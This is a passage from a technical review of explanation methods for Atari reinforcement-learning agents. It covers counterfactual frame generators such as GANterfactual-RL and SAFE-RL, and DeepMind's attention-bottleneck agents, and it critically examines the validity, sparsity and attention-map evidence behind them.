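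Simpler approaches tend to fail on one of these. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried editing pixels directly, but the resulting frames were either identical to the original or covered in "snow". They also searched 25 million recorded frames for the nearest one with a different action. Those frames were all real, but some showed many more aliens or a game that had just restarted. In an earlier workshop paper, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019) had pointed out that methods that swap or fill in regions of a photograph easily break the rules of a game. They therefore trained a generator.

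### Separating the scene from the action

The design resembles an earlier network that could redraw a flower in another colour while keeping its shape. Two lists of numbers represent each game frame. The first describes the scene but omits anything that would reveal the agent's action, and the second is the agent's policy. Changing the second list and redrawing the frame should then change only what matters to the action.

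Three networks learn to do this. The encoder $E$ compresses the frame $s$ into 16 numbers, and the generator $G$ redraws the frame from those numbers and the policy $\pi(s)$. Their shared loss is the squared error of the redrawn frame:

$$L_{AE}=\lVert G(E(s),\pi(s))-s\rVert^2.$$

With this loss alone, the generator ignores the policy, because the encoder's numbers are enough to redraw the frame. A third network, the discriminator $D$, therefore tries to predict the policy from the encoder's numbers, while the encoder learns to make the prediction as uncertain as possible:

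$$L_D=\lVert D(E(s))-\pi(s)\rVert^2,\qquad L_{Adv}=-\lambda\,H(D(E(s))),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. If the discriminator predicts (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for three actions, the entropy is 0.38. It reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three predictions are equal.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the frames change. Olson and colleagues found that low values produced nearly imperceptible edits and high values distorted the frames. They used 50 for most agents and 100 for one, to make its edits visible. The size of an edit therefore partly reflects this setting and doesn't show how close the agent was to acting differently.

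The training ignores any pixel already within about 2 brightness levels (out of 255) of the right value, so that tiny errors in thousands of background pixels don't outweigh a missing small object, such as a shot.

### Searching for a new policy

The generator still needs a policy to draw from. Setting the named action to 100% could give it an input unlike anything in training. Olson and colleagues instead search among the activations of the agent's last hidden layer, $A(s)$, which has 256 numbers. They first compress these to 128 with a *Wasserstein autoencoder*, which, like a variational autoencoder, learns a latent space where nearby points decode to plausible results. The steps for a frame $s$ and a named action $a'$ are:

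1. Run the agent on $s$ and compress its hidden activations to a point $E_w(A(s))$.
2. Move a copy of that point, $z_w$, by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert z_w-E_w(A(s))\rVert^2+\log\bigl(1-\pi(D_w(z_w),a')\bigr),$$

where $D_w$ turns the point back into hidden activations and $\pi(\cdot,a')$ is the probability the agent's last layer then gives to $a'$.

3. Read off the whole policy at the final point.
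4. Give the generator this policy and the original $E(s)$, and let it draw the new frame.

The second term pulls only weakly towards $a'$ when the agent is unlikely to choose it. Its slope with respect to the logit of $a'$ is minus the probability of $a'$, so the strength of the pull is 0.01 when that probability is 1% and 0.9 when it is 90%. The more usual $-\log\pi$ would pull hardest when $a'$ is least likely. The paper reports that many of the requested actions led to no change in the image, and the weak initial pull may be one reason.

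A more basic weakness is that the search finds only hidden activations for which the agent would choose $a'$. Nothing in training checks that the agent also chooses $a'$ when shown the frame generated from them.

### Treating each action as a kind of image

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced this design with a single image translator. Earlier image translators could turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra without changing the field behind it. *GANterfactual-RL* grouped frames into domains by the agent's action, such as going left or going right, then trained a translator called StarGAN to convert frames from one domain to another.

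StarGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a discriminator can't tell from real ones. Here the discriminator also learns to predict the agent's action from a frame. The generator's loss has three parts:

$$L_G=L_{adv}+\lambda_{cls}\,\bigl[-\log D_{cls}(a'\mid G(s,a'))\bigr]+\lambda_{rec}\,\lVert s-G(G(s,a'),a)\rVert_1,$$

with $\lambda_{cls}=1$ and $\lambda_{rec}=10$. The first part rewards realism. The second rewards a frame that the discriminator's classifier, $D_{cls}$, assigns to the named action. The third translates the new frame back to the original action $a$ and penalises any difference from the original frame, which discourages needless edits.

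The method needs only recorded frames and actions, not the agent's weights. The generator therefore learns to produce frames that a classifier trained to imitate the agent assigns to the target action. Where the classifier imitates the agent poorly, such a frame may leave the agent's action unchanged.

To prepare the recordings, Huber and colleagues had the agents take a random action one time in five, then discarded the frames with random actions, removed duplicates and balanced the number of frames per action. Without this preparation, the share of generated frames that made one Pac-Man agent choose the target action fell from 59% to 45%.

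### How often the action changes

Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents, trained with different rewards, and on two Space Invaders agents from Olson and colleagues. *Validity* is the share of generated frames on which the agent chooses the named action. *Sparsity* is the share of pixel values left unchanged.

| Agent | Validity, Olson | Validity, Huber | Sparsity, Olson | Sparsity, Huber | Seconds per frame, Olson | Seconds per frame, Huber |
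|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal reward | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.085 | 0.011 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.566 | 0.011 |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 6.180 | 0.011 |
| Space Invaders, can't see its own ship | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.020 | 0.011 |

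The Pac-Man agents had five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so a random choice would match the named action about 20% or 17% of the time. The older method did barely better than this rough baseline, even on its inventors' own agents. The newer method did much better but still failed on 30% to 54% of frames. Anyone using either method should run the agent on each generated frame and discard those on which it doesn't choose the named action.

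The third measure, *proximity*, is 1 minus the average change in pixel values, as a fraction of the maximum possible. It was 0.995 to 0.998 for the newer method and 0.992 to 0.995 for the older one. The scores are all close to 1 because most of an Atari frame never changes. In an 84 × 84 frame, deleting a 5 × 5 ghost that differs from its background by 128 brightness levels would give 0.998, so a score of 0.992 means as much change as deleting four or five such ghosts.

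### A missing ghost in Pac-Man

Huber and colleagues illustrate their method with a frame in which the agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner. A viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or failed to find the path. In the generated frame, the ghost is gone and the agent goes right, along the shortest path. Huber and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was avoiding the ghost.

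Other changes to the frame may have made the agent act differently, although the ghost's absence is the natural explanation. The method altered 27% to 55% of pixel values in the average Pac-Man frame, far more than a ghost covers. Painting over only the ghost in the original frame would show whether its absence is enough to change the action.

Another possible cause is how the researchers ran the agent on generated frames. The agent takes four consecutive images as input, but the method generates only one, so they repeated that image four times. This removes all motion from the input, so a ghost that was closing in on Pac-Man would no longer appear to approach, even if it were still in the picture. Repeating the unedited frame four times would test for this. If the agent already goes right on that input, the missing ghost does not explain the change in action. Such cases inflate validity,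 so it would be useful to know how often they occur across the whole test set.

Even if the agent leaves the shortest path because of the ghost, it may not be avoiding the ghost. Under the game's normal reward, eating ghosts after they turn blue earns the most points, so an agent might take a detour to reach a power pill and then eat the ghost. Removing the ghost would remove both reasons for the detour. Erasing the power pill and leaving the ghost in place would help to tell them apart.

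Patterns over many frames can be more convincing than a single picture. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The ship never moved in their counterfactual states for this agent, but it did in some of those for the normal agent. The comparison with the normal agent matters because a generator might also leave the ship in place if it draws small objects badly.

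### Confining the edit with a saliency map

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, tried to prevent scattered edits by giving the generator a saliency map $m$, with values between 0 and 1. A *fuse loss* penalises changes where the map is dark:

$$L_{fuse}=\lVert(s-s')\odot(1-m)\rVert_1.$$

Changing a pixel by 100 levels adds 10 to the first loss where the saliency is 0.9 and 90 where it is 0.1. The generator also predicts the saliency map of its new frame, and a second loss compares this prediction with the real map. A third loss, $-\log\pi(a'\mid s')$, uses the agent's own policy instead of an imitation of it. The generator edits all four images in the stack, so it can change how an object moves.

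An ablation tested the two saliency losses with a DQN agent on a simulated motorway. Without either loss, validity was 77% and the generator changed 78% of pixels. Adding only the fuse loss cut the changed pixels to 55%, and adding only the prediction loss raised validity to 95%. With both losses, validity was 100% and the generator changed 58% of pixels.

The Atari results are less clear. The table gives the range over three agents per game, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C.

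| Game | Measure | Olson | Huber | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Validity | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Pong | Pixels changed | 92–96% | 57–82% | 56–61% |
| Space Invaders | Validity | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Space Invaders | Pixels changed | 53–71% | 20–24% | 14–20% |
| Ms. Pacman | Validity | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |
| Ms. Pacman | Pixels changed | 90–93% | 72–74% | 56–57% |

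The method of Olson and colleagues did far better here than in the earlier comparison. Samadi and colleagues tuned its latent sizes and used different agents, but they also noticed that it drew the same scenes repeatedly in Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. A generator can reach 100% validity by drawing one picture that reliably makes the agent choose "left" and another that makes it choose "right". Those pictures explain nothing about the original frame, so validity is only meaningful alongside a measure of closeness.

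The fuse loss discourages the generator from editing anything outside the bright regions of the saliency map, even an object that matters. A counterfactual state that changes only those regions is therefore not independent evidence that the map is right.

Anyone re-implementing SAFE-RL from the paper should also check the generator's total loss. As printed, its signs favor frames that the discriminator classifies as fake, and it omits the reconstruction loss, even though the paper defines that term and gives it a weight of 10.

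### Impossible frames, multiple edits and noise

In one Seaquest example from Olson and colleagues, the generated frame contains two submarines, although no training frame did. The encoder's description probably still placed the submarine in its old position while the new policy suggested another, and the generator drew both. Their method also sometimes removed a shot from the frame. In the motorway environment, the method of Huber and colleagues moved a car off the road. The agent's response to such frames may mean little, as with other frames that the game can't produce.

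When a generated frame contains several plausible edits, it can also be unclear which of them changed the action. In the example Olson and colleagues used to teach people about counterfactual states, the ship has moved under a barrier and the barrier has been repaired. Either change could account for the new action, or the agent might need both. Running the agent on two more frames, one with only the ship moved and one with only the barrier repaired, would distinguish these cases. With $k$ separate edits there are $2^k$ combinations, which is manageable for three or four objects but not for changes spread over half the screen.

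The most serious difficulty is that an edit may work as *adversarial noise*, a pattern too faint for people to notice that still changes a network's output. Olson and colleagues chose not to judge their frames by the probability of the named action because adversarial images can score highly too. SAFE-RL is more exposed to this problem than the other two methods because it trains its generator directly against the agent's policy. Its Pong results give some reason for concern, since the generator changed more than half the pixels although the ball and paddles cover a small part of the screen. Most of the changes must therefore lie elsewhere. They may be harmless rounding errors, but measuring validity can't establish that.

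To test whether faint changes affected the agent's choice, one can restore every pixel that changed by less than, say, 10 brightness levels and run the agent again. If the action reverts, the visible edit alone wasn't enough to change it. Training against an imitation of the agent, as Huber and colleagues did, gives some protection from noise tailored to the agent but lowers validity. A generator could also satisfy the back-translation loss by hiding a faint copy of what it removed.

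Even if the generated frame is perfect, the earlier frames in the agent's input remain a problem. Samadi and colleagues argue that repeating one image, as GANterfactual-RL does, misleads the agent. Repetition also makes the translator's task harder, because the agent chose the recorded actions based on the full stack of four frames. In Pong, two identical images can have different actions if the ball was rising in one case and falling in the other. Editing all four frames avoids this, but the generator then has to keep the movement consistent across them. None of these methods can edit the memory of an agent with an LSTM.

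### Reaching the other action by playing

Another approach is to search for a sequence of moves that leads from the current state to one where the agent picks the named action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) argue in *RACCER* that two states can look alike and still be many moves apart. Their tree search minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: the number of moves, 1 minus the probability that the agent would make those moves, and 1 minus the probability that the sequence ends with the agent choosing the named action. For two moves with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.50, the second quantity is 1 − 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.665.

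The environment produces every state, so each one can be reached through actual play. Atari suits this search because the emulator can save and restore a game. But the search can't remove a ghost and leave everything else in place. After ten moves most objects will have shifted, so the result may show when the agent would act differently without isolating the reason.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compared the approaches on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, using a version of GANterfactual-RL for numerical features. This version took more than half a day to train and then generated each explanation in under a millisecond, but only 82% of its states were plausible. Three versions of the search produced only plausible states but took between 35 and 191 seconds each. One of them starts several steps in the past and looks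 for earlier moves that would have led to a different choice now.

Other recent methods vary the actions instead of the frame. *ACTER* (2024) and *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) look for alternative sequences of actions that would have led to a better outcome. *Look Back* (2026) uses a diffusion model of the Chrome dinosaur game to predict what would have happened after another action, given the same chance events as in the original game. It is meant for training agents, not for finding a frame on which an existing agent would choose differently.

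*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original question. One model predicts the state that would have followed the action a user expected. A second model, trained on play in reverse, generates a state that could have come before the predicted one. Singh and colleagues present this as the state in which the agent would have preferred the user's action. However, the real state would also be a valid output, since taking the expected action there leads to the same predicted state. The method therefore has to rely on the training data to favour states where the agent typically took that action. Singh and colleagues tested the pictures on people but don't report how often the agent chooses the expected action in the generated state.

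## Building an agent that must look through an attention bottleneck

Perturbation maps and generated frames both work backwards from the outputs of a trained agent. Another option is to train an agent whose design limits how much of the frame can reach the decision, and then record what gets through. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues at DeepMind trained Atari agents that receive each frame only as four weighted averages, whose weights form four attention maps. The agent must compute these maps to play, so an investigator gets them at every step without extra runs of the network.

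The attention is *soft*, meaning that every location gets some weight. This keeps the network differentiable, so gradient descent can train the attention along with the rest of the network.

### From the frame to the action

A vision network turns the frame into a grid of cells, and a controller reads the grid and chooses the action. At each step:

1. Convolutional layers shrink the 210 × 160 colour frame to a grid of 27 × 20 cells. A convolutional LSTM, whose memory is also a grid, combines this with what it stored from earlier frames. Each cell ends up with 128 numbers.
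2. The network splits these numbers into a *key* of 8, which determines how much weight the cell gets, and a *value* of 120, which carries the content to pass on.
3. It attaches 64 fixed numbers that mark the cell's position to both the key and the value, making them 72 and 184 numbers long.
4. The controller, an ordinary LSTM, produces four *queries* of 72 numbers each. It computes them from its state at the previous step, without any information from the new frame.
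5. The inner product of query $q^n$ with the key $K$ of each cell $(i,j)$ gives that cell's attention logit, and a softmax over the grid turns the logits into weights that sum to one:

$$\tilde A^n_{ij}=\sum_l q^n_l K_{ijl},\qquad A^n_{ij}=\frac{e^{\tilde A^n_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{\tilde A^n_{i'j'}}}.$$

6. The weighted sum of the values $V$ over all the cells is the *answer* to that query:

$$a^n_c=\sum_{i,j}A^n_{ij}V_{ijc}.$$

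7. The four answers and the four queries go to the controller, together with the previous action and reward. The controller outputs the policy's logits and the state value, and its new state produces the next queries.

One query with its map and its answer is called an *attention head*. The bottleneck is in step 6:

| Stage | Size | Total numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | 210 × 160 × 3 | 100,800 |
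| Values, without the position numbers | 27 × 20 × 120 | 64,800 |
| Four answers | 4 × 184 | 736 |

Of the 736 numbers, 480 carry content and 256 carry position, so the content shrinks by a factor of 135. The controller receives nothing else from the new frame, because the queries come from the controller's earlier state.

The maps can change in response to a new frame even though the queries can't, because the keys come from that frame. If a query already matches the keys of enemy ships, a ship that has just appeared will get weight immediately.

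Lovering (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, reimplemented the agent for a reproducibility challenge. The attention stage takes only a few lines of code. He reports no scores, so his work doesn't confirm the results. The preprint's main text mentions three convolutional layers, but its appendix lists two. The appendix is the better guide for rebuilding the agent, because two layers with strides of 4 and 2 give the 27 × 20 grid.

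### Keeping track of position

A sum over the grid comes out the same however the cells are arranged. Without the position numbers, the controller could learn that there is a ghost but not where it is. Each of the 64 numbers is the product of one wave across the height of the grid and one across its width, such as

$$S_{ij}=\cos(\pi u i/h)\,\cos(\pi v j/w),$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the grid's height and width, and $u$ and $v$ set how fast the waves vary. Mott and colleagues used four even and four odd waves in each direction, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 products.

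When a head splits its weight between two objects, the controller can distinguish this from attention to the point halfway between them, because positions are encoded at several frequencies. If a head puts half its weight on column 5 and half on column 15 of the 20, the slowest cosine is 0.71 at one and −0.71 at the other, so it averages to 0, which is also its value at column 10. But the cosine with twice that frequency averages to 0 over the two columns and is −1 at column 10. The position part of an answer therefore coarsely describes the whole attention map.

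### One head on four cells

Suppose the grid had only four cells and a query gave them logits of (3, 1, 0, 0). The exponentials are 20.09, 2.72, 1 and 1, so the weights are 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. On screen, this map would show one bright cell, one dim cell and two dark cells.

Suppose that one of the 120 content numbers is 1 in the first cell, 0 in the second, 10 in the third and 0 in the fourth. The answer for that number is 0.81 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.21. The third cell looks dark on the attention map but supplies about a third of the total. The map shows only the weights, but a cell's contribution also depends on the size of its values.

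One can test whether dark cells matter by removing them. In this example, dropping every weight below 0.081, a tenth of the largest, leaves the first two cells. Rescaling their weights to sum to one gives 0.88 and 0.12, and the answer falls from 1.21 to 0.88. If changes like this hardly affect how the agent plays, it doesn't need the dark cells. Mott and colleagues ran this test on whole games, as described below.

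### "What" and "where"

The first 8 numbers of a query multiply the key's content numbers and the other 64 multiply its position numbers, so each attention logit is the sum of a "what" part and a "where" part. A query whose position numbers are all zero gives weight to matching content anywhere on the screen, while one whose content numbers are all zero always gives the most weight to the same place, whatever is there. Most queries can mix content and position, for example to pick out enemies in the top left corner.

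To show which part dominates at each cell, Mott and colleagues subtracted the "where" part from the "what" part. They capped the difference at ±2.30 (the logarithm of 10), multiplied it by the attention weight, and coloured the cell red for "what" or blue for "where". In the example above, if content contributed 2.5 of the first cell's logit of 3 and position contributed 0.5, the difference would be 2.0. Multiplying by the attention weight of 0.81 would give 1.62, so the cell would be strongly red.

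In ten frames from the racing game Enduro, the attention heads seemed to serve different functions. One covered the horizon with a mixed query and turned red as it followed an approaching car. Another was mostly blue and stayed just ahead of the player's car. A third was mostly red and followed the player's car and the score.

The colours can mislead, though, because adding a constant to one part in every cell changes the difference between the parts but not the softmax output. If the "what" part were 5 in every cell and the "where" part ranged from 0 to 3, position alone would determine the map, yet every cell with any weight would be red. Subtracting each part's average over the grid before comparing them would fix this.

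### What the maps showed

Mott and colleagues overlaid the maps on recorded games and looked for recurring patterns. The maps most often highlighted the player, enemies, power-ups and the score. In Ms. Pacman and in Alien, another maze game, a bright streak also ran from the player's character along the corridors ahead. When the streak met a ghost, another path lit up or the character took a different route. Mott and colleagues call this forward planning.

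Another attention pattern is the "trip wire". In Space Invaders, the agent kept its attention on two spots, one on either side of its ship, and when a bullet crossed one of them, the ship moved the other way. In Breakout, attention first spread over the area around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. Once the ball reached that point, the paddle moved towards it.

The trip wires show an advantage of attention maps over blur maps. An attention map can be bright over empty space, where a blur map is always dark. However, the weights of each head must sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to read. A bright empty patch might therefore be a trip wire, or just where the head put weight that had to go somewhere.

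All these descriptions come from watching videos, and Mott and colleagues give no counts. A simple test of the trip wires would compare how often the ship dodges within a few steps of a bullet crossing the bright spot with how often it dodges bullets at the same distance that miss the spot. The planning claim needs a more careful test, because a purely reactive agent would also have to check the nearby corridors for ghosts, so a streak along a corridor is consistent with both planning and reacting. It would be evidence for planning if the streak predicted Pac-Man's next few turns better than the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts did.

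### A fish that was never there

Seaquest's enemies tend to arrive at regular times and places, so an agent could play well by memorising when to turn and fire. To test whether their agent did this, Mott and colleagues edited the frames to show a fish entering from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. They changed only the pixels, so the game program had no record of the fish and a shot couldn't destroy it.

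The agent attended to the fish, and the submarine moved towards it, fired and turned away. While the fish was still on the screen, the submarine turned back and fired again. One NeurIPS reviewer found this test extremely convincing.

The agent shot at the pasted-in fish, which is good evidence that it was responding to the picture and wasn't replaying a memorised sequence. This is weaker evidence about the attention maps, because an ordinary agent without a bottleneck might also have shot at the fish, and the paper doesn't report trying one. The paper also shows only one sequence. Pasting the fish in at many positions would test the link between the map and the behaviour by showing whether the submarine reliably fires when the fish gets high attention weight and fails to react when it gets little.

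### Removing the dark cells

The cut-off test gives more direct evidence about the maps. Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest to zero in trained agents, rescaled the rest and let the agents play. They ran each version 15 times and compared the average scores.

| Game | Score with the cut-off, relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pacman | 89% ± 13% |
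| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

The test matters because weights that look negligible on screen can add up over 540 cells. If one cell had the largest weight and every other cell had just under a tenth of it, the map would look like a single bright spot, but the dark cells would hold about 98% of the total weight. An agent that relied on those dark cells would play badly without them. These agents mostly kept their scores, so the information they need is in the brighter cells.

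The results are imprecise. None of the four differs clearly from 100%, but the Breakout figure is also compatible with losing a quarter of the score. The cut-off has no effect on a head whose weights are all within a factor of ten of one another, and Mott and colleagues found that some heads were sharply peaked while others were diffuse. For a diffuse head, the test can't narrow down which cells matter. The test also doesn't show that the agent needs every bright cell. Removing the brightest cells and keeping the rest would address that.

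### Agreement with blur maps

Mott and colleagues also made blur maps of an attention agent and an ordinary feedforward agent, both playing Ms. Pacman. They let the agent play more than 200 normal frames so that its memory was in a realistic state, then blurred the next frame at one point after another.

For both agents, the policy was most sensitive to the area around Pac-Man. The attention agent's blur map was sharper and matched the attention map of one of its heads. The agents differed more in what their value estimates depended on. The ordinary agent's estimate depended mostly on the score display, while the attention agent's depended on corridors further ahead, where a different head had its weight. This suggests that one head mainly served the policy and the other the value estimate.

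The agreement is informative because the two methods measure different things. A blur map shows that changing a region changes the output, which an attention map alone can't show. But the maps were compared by eye, and four heads give four chances to find a match. A correlation between each head's map and the blur map, averaged over a few hundred frames, would be more convincing.

Anyone who trained the attention agent to explain the ordinary one would have been misled about what the ordinary agent's value depends on.

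### Do the queries matter?

Attention is *top-down* when the controller's state determines the queries and *bottom-up* when the image alone determines the weights. Mott and colleagues also trained two bottom-up versions. One uses four learned queries that never change, and the other has no queries and weights each cell by the length of its key. All three versions trained on seven games, for two billion frames per game, or about a year of continuous play. Scores are human-normalised, so 0% is random play and 100% is a human player's score.

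| Game | Top-down queries | No queries | Fixed queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 2395.2% | 1798.1% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 334.1% | 285.3% |
| Amidar | 903.6% | 547.5% | 225.7% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 126.4% | 88.0% |
| Ms. Pacman | 414.3% | 199.6% | 198.4% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.5% | 274.8% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 49.4% | 1435.9% |
| Median | 541.1% | 274.5% | 274.8% |

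The paper reports significant drops without top-down queries in six of the seven games, but the final scores show them in five. In Enduro, the agents tied at about 275%, probably because they had reached a ceiling, since the two baselines without attention scored about the same. The Enduro score is also the median for both bottom-up versions, so comparing the medians (541.1% and about 275%) is less informative than comparing the scores for each game. In the five games with a clear difference, the top-down agent scored 1.5 to 4.3 times as much as the better bottom-up version.

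Seaquest showed the opposite result, with the top-down agent scoring 28.2%. Mott and colleagues suggest that the game needs little sequential decision making because its enemies follow such a regular pattern. That doesn't explain why the version without queries also did badly, at 49.4%. And in the paper's main results, the top-down agent scored 546.5% on Seaquest. The agent in the main results may have trained for longer, or Seaquest scores may vary greatly between training runs. Either way, one row from one run is too little evidence to support a theory about the game.

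The comparison also leaves open why top-down queries help. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that, unlike fixed queries, they change over time and also reflect what the agent is currently trying to do. The reviewer proposed training an agent whose attention follows a fixed schedule, with one learned mask for each time step. Mott and colleagues replied that the bottom-up versions can already vary over time, because the convolutional LSTM has a memory, but that the LSTM can't carry information across the whole screen, because it passes information only between neighbouring cells. This argument is reasonable, but it isn't experimental evidence. The meta-reviewer accepted the paper and asked for some of the suggested experiments. The preprint has no agent with scheduled attention.

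### The price in score

Over the full set of games, the attention agent's median score in the preprint is 407.1%, compared with 284.5% for the feedforward baseline and 45.0% for a baseline with an LSTM. (The scores in the table of individual games have medians of 401.1% and 275.0% for the first two agents, so the reported figures probably leave out one game.) The bottleneck therefore doesn't seem to hurt performance much overall.

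The individual games are much more uneven. The attention agent beat the feedforward baseline in 26 games, lost in 26 and tied in five. Some of the differences are enormous:

| Game | Feedforward baseline | Attention agent |
|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 39.8% | 1844.3% |
| Amidar | 50.9% | 1138.9% |
| Asteroids | 75.3% | 626.3% |
| Battle Zone | 151.9% | 2.1% |
| Kangaroo | 178.9% | 0.6% |
| Tennis | 307.4% | 0.7% |
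| Chopper Command | 5885.2% | 12.3% |

The attention agent's gains may not come from attention, because the agent also has two kinds of memory that the feedforward baseline lacks. Both baselines also use a deeper vision network than the attention agent does.

Its collapses are more worrying if you want an interpretable agent for a particular game. Battle Zone was even one of the six games used to choose the training settings. A reviewer asked why the agent couldn't at least match the baselines by spreading its weight evenly. Mott and colleagues replied that even weights would average the whole screen together and lose all local detail. They also suspected a problem with learning from delayed rewards, because the agent must already be attending to the right place before a reward can strengthen the connection. If a head never gives weight to a distant tank early in training, the agent can't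 learn through that head that the tank matters. The paper doesn't test this explanation or show whether the maps from the failed games contain clues to what went wrong.

### How much of the screen is behind one bright cell

According to the published abstract, the attention mechanism allows "direct observation of the information used by the agent to ...". The forced sum and the cut-off test partly support this, because what the controller takes from the new frame comes through the answers, and mostly from the bright cells. But a bright cell isn't the same as a bright patch of the screen.

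Neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart, so an overlay draws each one as a square of about 8 × 8 pixels. But the numbers in each cell depend on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels, about 20 times the area of the square, because the first filter covers 8 × 8 pixels and moves 4 at a time, the next combines 4 × 4 of its outputs, and the convolutional LSTM combines 3 × 3 of those. The agent may therefore be reading an object up to 18 pixels from the centre of a bright cell.

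The convolutional LSTM extends this further because each cell also receives the stored contents of its eight neighbours at every step, so information can travel 8 pixels per step. A cell in the middle of the grid can hold information from anywhere on the screen after 11 steps, or about 0.7 seconds of play when each action lasts four images. A corner cell needs about 1.6 seconds. A trained network may still keep its information local. To check this, one could change pixels far from a cell over the previous second of play and measure how much the cell's 120 content numbers change. Mott and colleagues don't report such a measurement.

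Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, found signs of the problem in the published videos. In Space Invaders, the weight on the enemies was shifted to the top left in one head and to the bottom left in another. They blame the overlapping filters, which make the same object appear in several cells. The different directions of the shifts fit this explanation, whereas a misaligned overlay would move every head's map the same way.

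Pham and Cangelosi also judged the maps to be almost random in four games. Their companion page, *pay attention to windows*, lists the agent's scores in those games: 743.6% in Boxing, 643.9% in Crazy Climber, 64.1% in Ice Hockey and 12.3% in Chopper Command. The Chopper Command map may be accurate, since that agent had barely learned to play. The maps for Boxing and Crazy Climber are harder to explain, because those agents play far better than people and must be getting useful information from somewhere. Perhaps information from elsewhere on the screen reaches the bright cells. However, Pham and Cangelosi were promoting a rival method, and they judged the maps by eye.

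Their own design uses filters that don't overlap, so each cell depends on one small patch of the input, and its single map looks sharper and lines up better with the screen. But the design multiplies each cell by its weight and passes on the whole grid instead of summing over it, so later layers could amplify cells that the map shows as dark. That gives us less reason to trust that the dark areas don't matter.

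### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers had a similar argument. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers with attention and compared the weight on each word with how strongly the word affected the output, measured by gradients. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. On film reviews, the correlation was about 0.37 when attention was applied to the states of a recurrent network, which mixes each word with the words around it, and about 0.65 when it was applied to each word separately. They suspected that the mixing lowered the correlation, because the weights apply to the mixed states but the heatmap displays them on the original words.

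The Atari agent has the same weakness because its attention also reads from a recurrent network. The weakness may be milder at first, since each cell starts from a limited patch of the frame, while the text model could draw on the whole review at once.

Jain and Wallace also showed that very different attention weights could give nearly the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but Jain and Wallace could shift the weight to words such as "was" without changing the prediction. This makes it hard to argue that the model classified the review as negative because of "waste".

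Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that nobody had shown a trained model that would produce those alternative weights. The weights come from a component trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had detached them and adjusted them separately for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter managed to train complete models that made the same predictions with different weights, but those weights couldn't differ as much as Jain and Wallace's. They also noted that such substitutions are especially easy when the output is a single number.

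The Atari agent's design makes substitution harder. Its controller receives 736 numbers, and 256 of them describe the shapes of the attention maps, so moving attention weight elsewhere changes the controller's input even if the content is identical. But the controller could learn to ignore those numbers, and the cut-off test removes only small weights. A stronger test would search for very different maps that leave the policy unchanged on a recorded frame.

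Wiegreffe and Pinter suggested two other checks that also suit Atari agents. The first is to retrain the model with all attention weights forced to be equal. On some of their text datasets this made almost no difference, and they argued that attention can't explain a model that doesn't need it. The fixed-query comparison is the nearest equivalent for Atari, and it suggests that changing queries are useful in at least five games. The second check is to train the same model from several random starting points and compare the weights. Mott and colleagues found similar patterns across different games, but they don't report whether two agents trained on the same game produce similar maps. If one Ms. Pacman agent has streaks along the corridors and another with the same score doesn't, the streaks are particular to the first agent and the game doesn't require them.

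### From what the agent reads to what it does

Even a perfectly accurate map shows only where the agent read information. If a head puts most of its weight on a ghost, the agent might be running away from it, chasing it because it has turned blue, or using it to estimate how long the game will last. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps may not fully explain the agent's behavior.

The bottleneck makes the next step easier because there are only four answers to test. An investigator can replace one head's answer with its average over many frames, leave the other three alone, and record the changes in the logits and the state value. If the head is on a ghost to Pac-Man's left and replacing its answer raises the logit for "left", the information from that head was discouraging a move towards the ghost, which fits avoidance. If the logit falls, chasing is more likely. Averaging an answer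 can produce a combination that the controller never received in training, so repeating the test with answers recorded at other moments of play is worthwhile.

This test covers only the current step. The controller might read the ghost's position now, store it, and turn because of it 20 steps later, when every head has moved elsewhere. The map at the turn would be dark where the ghost is, even though the ghost caused the turn. To catch such cases, the investigator has to replace the answer at the earlier step, let the memory carry the change forward through the recorded frames, and compare the logits at the turn.

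## Restricting information by patches, masks and noise

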